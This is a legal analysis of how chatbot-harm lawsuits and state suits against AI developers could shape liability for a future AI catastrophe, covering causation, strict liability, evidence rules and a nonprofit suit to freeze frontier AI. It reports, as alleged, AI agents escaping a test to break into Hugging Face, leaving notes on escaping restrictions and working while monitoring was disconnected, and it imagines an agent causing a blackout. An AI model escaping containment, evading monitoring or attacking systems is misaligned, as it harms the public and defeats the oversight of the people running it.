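In a suicide case, jurors have to decide whether a chatbot's words changed what a troubled person did. After the attack, they would have to decide whether the man could have made the weapon without this model, perhaps with textbooks or a competitor's chatbot. A win for the Raines would offer almost no guidance on that question. The developer's argument that he could have would become stronger as more companies released equally capable models. The blackout's victims could prove causation more easily if the agent's logs recorded each command it sent.

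Victims also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the blackout's victims would have to show that the tests would probably have revealed the danger and that managers would have acted on the results. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that causation may be hard to prove because AI models are opaque.

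Ramakrishnan is more optimistic because courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Navy doctors prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. If an appeals court applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's allegedly rushed tests of GPT-4o, the blackout's victims could cite its decision.

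Ramakrishnan also proposes a new rule that would connect the two kinds of case more directly. When a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, jurors could infer without further evidence that its developer was careless. His example is chatbots that encourage suicide, but the rule fits an agent that breaks into a power grid even better. A court that adopted this rule in *Raine* would help the blackout's victims more than one that ruled that ChatGPT is a product.

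### Speech and action

In lawsuits over the attack, the developer would invoke the First Amendment and argue that its model gave information to a reader. A broad appellate ruling that protects chatbot output could defeat many of the victims' claims. Their claim that the developer ignored two flags would be more likely to survive, because it concerns the company's conduct rather than what the model wrote.

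In the blackout, the agent's commands harmed people by switching off machines, not by informing or persuading anyone. The law treats hacking as conduct, even though people do it by typing. Even if the Raines lost completely on free speech, the blackout's victims could probably continue their lawsuit. The agent might have tricked an employee into revealing a password, but the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

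### Executives, suppliers and damages

Executives can be liable for wrongs they personally take part in, but not just for running a company. The Raines allege that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If they prove this and an appeals court upholds a verdict against him, later victims could make a similar claim against the executive who approved the agent.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further by making officers and directors personally liable after certain catastrophes. They could be liable if the company had not hired independent investigators to look for such risks, or if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Executives could not compensate 20,000 families from their own money, but personal liability would give them more to fear from a disaster that bankrupts the company.

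Suppliers may be better able to pay damages. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. That theory requires a defective product, so it would not help victims of the blackout, who would have to show that a cloud provider or testing firm was itself negligent. Ramakrishnan would hold many suppliers liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and perhaps exempt non-profit testers altogether. That seems sensible for testers, because a small organisation might otherwise refuse to examine dangerous models.

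Much of the damage from the blackout would go uncompensated even if the victims won. People can recover damages for injuries and burst pipes, but a shop that only lost sales usually can't. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused to compensate the people who had hired the boat and could not use it. Courts are also cautious about negligence claims for purely emotional harm. The lawsuits over delusions could lead them to relax that limit, but this would not help the shops. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should create a duty to prevent AI agents from causing financial losses through acts that would be crimes if people committed them. Judges have little occasion to consider such a duty in the current chatbot cases.

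### Weil's case for strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence is an adequate rule for an AI catastrophe. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that existing law exposes developers to substantial liability, but that it is uncertain how courts will apply it. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project in October 2024 to identify principles for AI cases.

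Weil argues for a stricter rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In negligence cases, he argues, courts examine what precautions someone took but rarely consider whether they should have undertaken the activity at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether he was speeding but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer could release a model that nobody knows how to make safe and avoid liability for the harm it causes by following every established safety practice.

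Strict liability would not be enough by itself, because a developer can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil would therefore use punitive damages to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when their systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If 1,000 such near misses are likely for each catastrophe, a court could add $5 billion to the damages for each near miss, which the developer could pay. If only ten are likely, the court would have to add $500 billion each time, far more than the developer could pay, so the threat of damages would be a much weaker deterrent.

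Few of the chatbot cases would qualify as near misses. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the extra damages should depend on whether the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also make a catastrophe less likely. Making ChatGPT less flattering might have helped Adam Raine, but it would do little to prevent a biological attack. Better review of flagged accounts could help prevent both a school shooting and a biological attack, so Tumbler Ridge is a more plausible near miss. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is an even more plausible near miss for the blackout.

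Weil concedes that, under his proposal, a developer could work hard to prevent small accidents and leave the larger danger untouched. He also acknowledges that punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and says that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A $5 billion award over one death would be hundreds of times the usual compensation. An earlier decision let courts consider the harm that a defendant's plan could have caused, which gives Weil some support, but probably not enough for awards this large.

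### The replies to Weil

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's account of negligence. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for releasing a model that nobody can make safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil still argues that negligence doesn't apply to dangers that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan has the better reading of the law, though plaintiffs would still struggle to persuade a jury that a company should never have released a popular product.

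Ramakrishnan's other objection is that AI benefits many people who never pay the developer. If a developer had to pay for every mistaken diagnosis but received little of the value of the correct ones, it might stop its model from discussing health at all. Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could do this precisely enough for the developer to keep allowing a particular useful answer. This is a good argument against strict liability for ordinary chatbot advice, but a weaker one for an agent that can break into power grids, because the possible harm is so large.

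Two other scholars focus on insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would make companies buy coverage that duplicates insurance people already have. The added cost could leave potential victims worse off even if they became safer. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would apply strict liability only where it suits the remaining risk, which depends on who can reduce that risk and who can insure it. He excludes AI financial advice because a market crash hurts everyone at once. A catastrophe from a widely used model would pose the same problem for insurers.

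### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns below apply strict liability to his figures:

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Average harm to society | Average loss to developer | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
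| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic one, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, since a careful company can avoid liability. His figures support this only if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, in which case the developer would choose it and pay $50 million instead of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the basic one would still be cheaper, even with the risk of bankruptcy.

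A developer with $40 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability. This strengthens the case for another of Weil's proposals, which is to require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave there, 2026). An insurer with billions at stake would have its own reasons to demand better safety. But there are also limits to what insurers can pay. At $10 million a death, close to the value US agencies use, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about a third of the annual output of the US economy.

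Weil accepts that no lawsuit can follow human extinction, or a catastrophe that stops the courts from working. The courts may also be too slow. The social media plaintiffs needed more than four years to get their first verdict, and AI could change a lot in that time. Judges have to wait for a case, but a legislature could announce strict liability in advance, as Weil recommends.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability might even make a developer more reckless, because a company facing ruin over one disaster has little left to lose and might take greater risks to recover. He also worries that the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating dangers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) recommends disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers, which could reduce this problem. Ramakrishnan, who wrote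 in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature, now thinks that governments urgently need to require safety checks before harm occurs. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues instead that liability should be the main tool. For harms that a developer could never pay for, Ramakrishnan's position is more convincing.

### What a defence win could do

A defence win in the chatbot cases could leave victims of an AI catastrophe worse off than if nobody had sued, depending on the court's reasoning. A ruling that Adam Raine's suicide broke the chain of causation would hardly affect them. But if a court held that developers owe no duty of care to the people their users attack, or that the First Amendment protects everything a chatbot writes, a developer sued over a catastrophe would cite that ruling to get the case dismissed before discovery.

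The Florida State University suits carry the greatest risk of setting a bad precedent for victims of an AI catastrophe. Florida's courts have been unwilling to require even psychiatrists to warn potential victims, and OpenAI's systems are not known to have flagged the gunman. If the Eleventh Circuit rejected the claims on free-speech grounds, its decision would bind federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Lawyers for victims of the hypothetical attack could point out that the developer in their case had ignored two warnings, but they would have to overcome a precedent set in a case with much weaker facts.

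OpenAI can also influence which cases reach an appeals court by settling those with the strongest evidence against it and fighting the ones it expects to win. Each family has good reason to accept a settlement, so appellate decisions may come disproportionately from weak cases against the company.

Plaintiffs' victories could also prompt Congress to limit AI developers' liability. After cities and victims sued gun manufacturers, Congress gave the industry broad protection in 2005 from liability for crimes people commit with its products, and AI developers could ask for something similar. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil was already arguing against proposals for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. A federal immunity law passed in response to suicide verdicts could also block claims over the attack or the blackout, unless it made an exception for catastrophes.

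## Could documents from chatbot cases be used in a case over catastrophic risk?

Suppose the head of a developer's safety team asks for four more weeks to test how a new chatbot behaves in long conversations with distressed users. An executive refuses in a memo, because a competitor is about to launch. A teenager who used the chatbot dies, and his parents' lawyers obtain the memo in discovery. Three years later, an agent that the same developer runs internally escapes from a test and causes a nine-day blackout. The victims sue, and their lawyers want to show the memo to the jury.

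A protective order in the first case may stop the parents' lawyers from passing the memo on, but the blackout's victims can ask the developer for it directly. They can request every document in which a manager refused a safety team more time, and the developer can't easily overlook a memo it has already produced once. Whether jurors then see it depends on what the victims want to prove with it. The main rules would probably work out like this for them, and for a second family whose child used the same chatbot:

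| Rule | Second family | Blackout victims |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the danger | Strong evidence | Weak, unless the missing tests also covered agents |
| Limits on evidence of other acts | Little difficulty, because both cases concern the same release | The main obstacle |
| Safety fixes made after both teenagers died | Federal courts exclude them as proof of fault; California allows them for strict liability | Usually admissible, because they came before the blackout |
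| Issue preclusion | Possible if the first jury made a specific finding | Very unlikely |
| The executive's deposition | Usable if the cases are coordinated | Usable in federal court, harder in California |

### What the memo can prove

A document is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that what its author wrote is true, and courts normally exclude hearsay. They make an exception for a company's own words. In federal court, plaintiffs can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job. California's exception covers only people with authority to speak for the company, which an executive usually has but a junior tester may not. Plaintiffs can still use the tester's email to show that an executive read a warning, because the executive was on notice even if the warning was wrong.

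For the second family, the memo is close to ideal evidence of notice because it shows the executive knew that his own safety team thought the chatbot needed more testing with distressed users. The blackout's victims have to prove that the developer should have foreseen a different danger. When a plaintiff uses earlier incidents to prove a defect, courts require them to be quite similar to the plaintiff's own. Courts require less similarity when the incidents only have to show notice, but an earlier incident must still have drawn attention to the danger that later hurt somebody, and a suicide doesn't alert anyone to the risk that an agent will attack a power grid.

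The victims could describe the danger more broadly, as releasing or running AI systems without finishing the tests. But almost any two accidents at a technology company look alike when described that broadly, so a careful judge would probably want a closer connection, such as an earlier case of an agent breaking out of a test.

Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars the victims from arguing that a developer that cut corners once probably did so again, and California has a similar rule. A party can't use someone's past acts to show that they have a certain character and acted accordingly, but it can use those acts for other purposes, such as proving knowledge, a plan or the absence of a mistake.

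Another rule allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice. One memo doesn't establish a routine, but if documents from several chatbot cases together showed that executives had refused similar requests before six of the last seven launches, the victims could argue that refusal was the company's routine.

A judge may still exclude the memo if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors who learn that a teenager died after the executive refused more tests may want to punish the company for that death. The lawyers would also have to explain the earlier case, and the developer would want to respond, so the trial could spend days on a different product. A judge could reduce the problem by removing any reference to the death. If the victims sought punitive damages, they would face a further limit, because the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v.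 Campbell* that courts can't base them on dissimilar acts.

The most likely way for the jury in the blackout case to see the memo is through the executive's testimony. If he says that the company never goes ahead until its safety team is satisfied, the victims' lawyers can use the memo to contradict him. A well-prepared witness would avoid saying that, but he would then give up one of the most reassuring things a developer can tell a jury.

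### Safety fixes

Suppose that after both teenagers' deaths, the developer gives its safety team the power to delay a launch. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the families from using that change to prove that the company was negligent or the chatbot defective. Without such a rule, companies might hesitate to fix things. The families can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a delay was feasible if the company denies it.

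California protects companies less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle plunged into a canyon, and the manufacturer later switched the model's gearbox housing from aluminium to iron. The California Supreme Court let jurors hear about the switch because the state's rule against using later fixes as evidence covers negligence and similar fault, not strict liability. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unchanged just to keep a fix out of evidence.

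The developer made the same fix before the blackout's victims were hurt, so in their case it isn't a later fix. They could therefore tell the jury that the developer had given its safety team a veto over chatbot launches but not over internal tests of agents. If a company already takes a precaution in one part of its business, that is good evidence that it could have taken it in another. The developer might answer that a launch and an internal test are very different, but it would have to explain why the internal test of a more dangerous system needed less supervision.

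### Verdicts and depositions

If the Raines, the first family, win their case, later plaintiffs may ask a judge to treat part of the verdict as settled. Issue preclusion stops a party from contesting an issue again after losing on it. In California, the issue must be identical to one that the parties actually litigated and that the first court had to decide to reach its final judgment. The rule binds only those who took part in the first case or were closely connected to a party. A verdict against OpenAI could therefore bind the company in later cases, but a verdict against the Raines would not bind other families.

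In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court let federal judges apply the doctrine in favor of plaintiffs who had no part in the first case. It also told judges to consider fairness, including whether the defendant had reason to fight hard the first time and whether other verdicts had favored the defendant. Those concerns are serious in mass litigation. In *Hardy v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a federal appeals court refused to bind asbestos makers to an earlier verdict, partly because it was unclear when that jury thought the companies' duty to warn had begun.

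A general verdict for Adam Raine's parents would create the same uncertainty. Jurors might blame the testing, the safeguards or the lack of a warning, and later judges couldn't tell which. Lawyers could reduce the problem by asking for a special verdict with separate written answers. Even a specific finding that the developer released its chatbot negligently wouldn't help the blackout's victims, because whether it tested an agent negligently is a different issue. If the company settles first, there is usually no finding to which preclusion could apply.

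Depositions are easier to reuse, at least in federal court. If the executive answered questions about the memo under oath while he worked for the developer, the victims can normally use his answers against the company. California is more restrictive. In *Berroteran v. Superior Court* (2022), a truck buyer wanted to use depositions that Ford employees had given in earlier suits. The California Supreme Court decided that such testimony generally can't be used at a later trial, because a company has little reason to question its own witnesses at an ordinary discovery deposition.

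The victims could take the executive's deposition again. Their lawyers could still use the old transcript to plan their questions and to challenge him if his account changed. Lawyers who expect both kinds of case can also record a deposition specifically for use at trial, which gives the company more reason to question its own witness thoroughly.

### What regulators can combine

Regulators can collect documents about both chatbot harm and catastrophic risk without waiting for a lawsuit that connects the two. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to an account of an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. The agency had already questioned OpenAI in its inquiry into companion chatbots. Its staff could compare how the same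 managers responded to warnings about children and about AI agents before a judge had to decide whether a jury could see both.

Victims don't get access to documents just because a regulator has them. The FTC must keep most of what it collects this way confidential unless it brings a case or another exception applies. The government can't always get documents from private lawsuits either. In *Martindell v. ITT* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't get deposition transcripts covered by a protective order simply by asking for them. A grand jury, which investigates crimes, has more power, and the Ninth Circuit has held that its subpoena overrides a protective order.

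State attorneys general took steps to preserve evidence about AI agents before suing over them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, telling OpenAI to keep eleven categories of documents and warning of court penalties if it destroyed them. One category covers concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing models. This would clearly cover a memo in which an executive refused to let staff watch an agent's test more closely. It is less clear whether the category would cover a refusal to test how a chatbot treats distressed users, because the request refused was for more tests, not safer ones.

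The letter itself could become evidence. The attorneys general told OpenAI that its tests posed an imminent risk and asked it to stop the ones that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. If a similar test later caused a disaster, the victims could use the letter to show that 15 states had warned OpenAI's chief executive personally, and they would not need any documents from chatbot cases to do so.

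### One company, different dangers

The best argument for using chatbot records in a catastrophe case is that the same managers oversee both kinds of risk. The same executives may approve a release, set the deadline and tell the public that the model is safe. Some evidence about catastrophic-risk testing already appears in a chatbot case. In their lawsuit over a suicide, the Raines cite a press report about the catastrophic-risk team's rushed week of GPT-4o tests.

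The overlap is clearest in how companies review dangerous accounts. According to Edelson PC, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who had judged the shooter to be a credible and specific threat. If OpenAI's records confirm this, they would be a real counterpart to the imagined memo. In Jane Doe's case, OpenAI flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and later restored it. Records of how reviewers handle such flags would be useful to the victims of a biological attack, particularly if the attacker's account went through the same process.

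The developer would argue that most chatbot records don't concern catastrophic risk. Different specialists test for self-harm and for biological misuse, and they look for different failures. How a model responds to distressed users may not show whether it could help someone build a weapon or hack a computer system. A developer might also reasonably delay a launch over biological risks but not over excessive flattery. By the time of a catastrophe, it may have replaced the managers, the tests and the model, as OpenAI has already done with GPT-4o.

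For biological misuse and loss of control, the developer is right about most of these records. The results of a self-harm test reveal almost nothing about either danger. But the reason a manager gave for skipping the test can reveal more. If the executive in the example wrote that an earlier test had covered long conversations, his memo shows one technical judgement, possibly a mistaken one. If he wrote that no test would move the launch date, he was describing how the company made release decisions. That second memo would be worth litigating over in the blackout case, though it wouldn't prove that anyone rushed the agent's test.

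Lawyers in the chatbot cases can therefore choose how much to request. A family that asks only for tests of self-harm safeguards will get a narrow set of records, but if it alleges a rushed launch, as the Raines do, it can ask for all the records about the release, including the tests for catastrophic risks and any messages about cutting those tests short.

### States put both subjects into one suit

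A state that sues over chatbots and agents together doesn't need to carry evidence from one case to the other, and Florida's suit shows how this can happen. Florida sued in June 2026, mainly to change OpenAI's marketing and its use of children's data, according to the demands listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General also asked the court to hold Altman personally liable, alleging "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The Hugging Face break-in came a month after the state sued.

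In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party.

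*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida filed a motion citing as evidence the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. In the same motion, Florida asks the judge to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed limits like these and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

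After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI can argue that the pause makes an emergency order unnecessary, and Florida can reply that a company able to pause voluntarily could also obey an order to pause. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

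The eight states that sued in October also ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that these models share human values, Claims Journal reports. No developer can guarantee this with current methods, so the condition would amount to a ban. OpenAI responded publicly that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

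Of the states, Iowa went furthest in addressing catastrophic risk, with a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Its attorney general had led the August letter, which gives a good idea of what the state thinks went wrong. According to the letter, OpenAI ran the agent without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and didn't check that the test was isolated. The agent carried out more than 17,000 hostile actions, and OpenAI learned that its own system was responsible only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

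The letter also lists earlier warnings, all taken from press reports. An agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions, monitoring had been found disconnected in earlier tests, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several tests at once. If Iowa's count survives, the state could ask for the records behind each of these reports. Those records would be directly relevant to a case like the blackout.

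The count has an obvious weakness, because consumer-protection law mainly concerns what a company sells and what it tells buyers, and nobody in Iowa bought the agent in OpenAI's test. Iowa will probably have to connect the test with OpenAI's public promises about safety, or persuade the court that its law covers dangerous business conduct more generally. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter, but only Iowa brought a separate count over testing, which suggests that the others saw this weakness or preferred to include the agents in their deception claims.

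California has now combined the subjects too. Its November suit covers OpenAI's safety claims for ChatGPT, and Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the state is also suing over the Hugging Face break-in.

### The November complaint

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze the most advanced AI development at five companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. None of the groups claims to represent anyone killed by a chatbot.

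The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The second would bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents involving AI agents rather than suicides: the Hugging Face break-in, an attempt to hack a university library, the access to Australian health data and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the groups sued, Anthropic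 told investors that a catastrophic incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

The groups needed no discovery to find these statements, and the companies can hardly deny having made them. The statements are strong evidence that the companies foresee a catastrophe in general, but much weaker evidence that any company handled the risk unreasonably, since a careful developer might give the same warning. Internal records could provide the missing evidence by showing what managers did after a warning about a particular system.

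California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over technical violations. Voters then restricted private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers met that requirement by alleging that they wouldn't have bought locks without the inaccurate "Made in U.S.A." labels.

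The nonprofits can't rely on a purchase like that. Instead, they say that Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks, according to EconoTimes. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) helps them. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that the staff time a doctors' association spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as lost money or property. The spending must be a response to a threat to the group's mission, and it can't just be the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

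Irreplaceable therefore has a reasonable chance of getting past this obstacle, but it may have to show a loss caused by each company's practices. The incidents at the start of the complaint come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the connection to Meta looks weaker. An attorney general suing under the same law doesn't have to show any lost money, which gives California's own suit an advantage.

The order itself will be harder to get. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the development of artificial general intelligence. Computer-crime laws give some support to the claim about systems that hack others. No statute bans developing a more capable model, so to challenge that, the groups must rely on the vaguer concept of unfairness or on their argument that the companies are creating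 a public nuisance. California judges can also decline a claim under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and freezing five companies' research would come close to that.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the groups have good evidence of control problems but a much harder case for the freeze. He objects that they confuse an incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it. Nobody fully understands aircraft or medicines, he argues, but people use them because they can test and monitor them. The comparison partly helps the plaintiffs, since regulators must approve both before companies can sell them. It supports an order requiring independent tests better than a freeze, and a judge worried by the evidence might prefer that narrower order.

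Evidence from chatbot cases could be more useful in this suit than in a claim for damages. A judge, not a jury, decides whether to grant an injunction, so a teenager's death is less likely to distort the decision. The judge also has to consider whether the conduct is likely to continue. Memos showing that the same executives repeatedly overruled their safety staff would help rebut the companies' most natural defence, that they can be trusted to supervise themselves.

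Meta declined to comment on the suit, Claims Journal reports, and no company had answered in court by 13 November. A man in Hawaii has sued OpenAI on a similar theory. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he writes that his suit accuses the company of creating a nuisance by releasing increasingly capable systems without adequate safeguards.

Users have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition, so safety may be a poor legal defence. But the users' lawyers could still ask why the companies agreed to slow down, and the answer may be in internal assessments of the same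 dangers that concern the nonprofits. In this case, the companies might want a court to see those assessments.

### Do chatbot suits distract from prevention?

The worry that suits over existing harms draw money away from preventing a catastrophe is fairly weak, because firms like Edelson would otherwise probably spend the money on other injury suits rather than on AI safety research. Some people also worry that the suits draw attention away from preventing a catastrophe.

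Chatbot lawsuits could draw attention away from catastrophic risk. A developer facing dozens of suits over teenagers has good reason to move engineers to parental controls and crisis safeguards, and legislators may feel they have dealt with AI once they pass a law on companion chatbots. Researchers have more often studied the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that the public can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another, although the experiments didn't test how companies or legislators divide their time.

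The recent suits are mostly evidence against the objection. Florida first focused on children and marketing but was asking about new models within four months. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the November plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups, so organisations that work on present harms chose to sue over a future one. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta over harm to children. Irreplaceable even bases its right to sue on having been diverted from its other work to AI risk.

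A settlement with the states is a more serious danger. OpenAI could offer them money, stricter age checks and limits on how ChatGPT talks to teenagers, much as Meta did, if they drop all their claims. Attorneys general could present that to voters as a victory, and the claims about agents would end before anyone had produced documents on how OpenAI tests them. States could avoid this by settling the claims about children separately, or by requiring OpenAI to release its agent-testing records as part of any deal.
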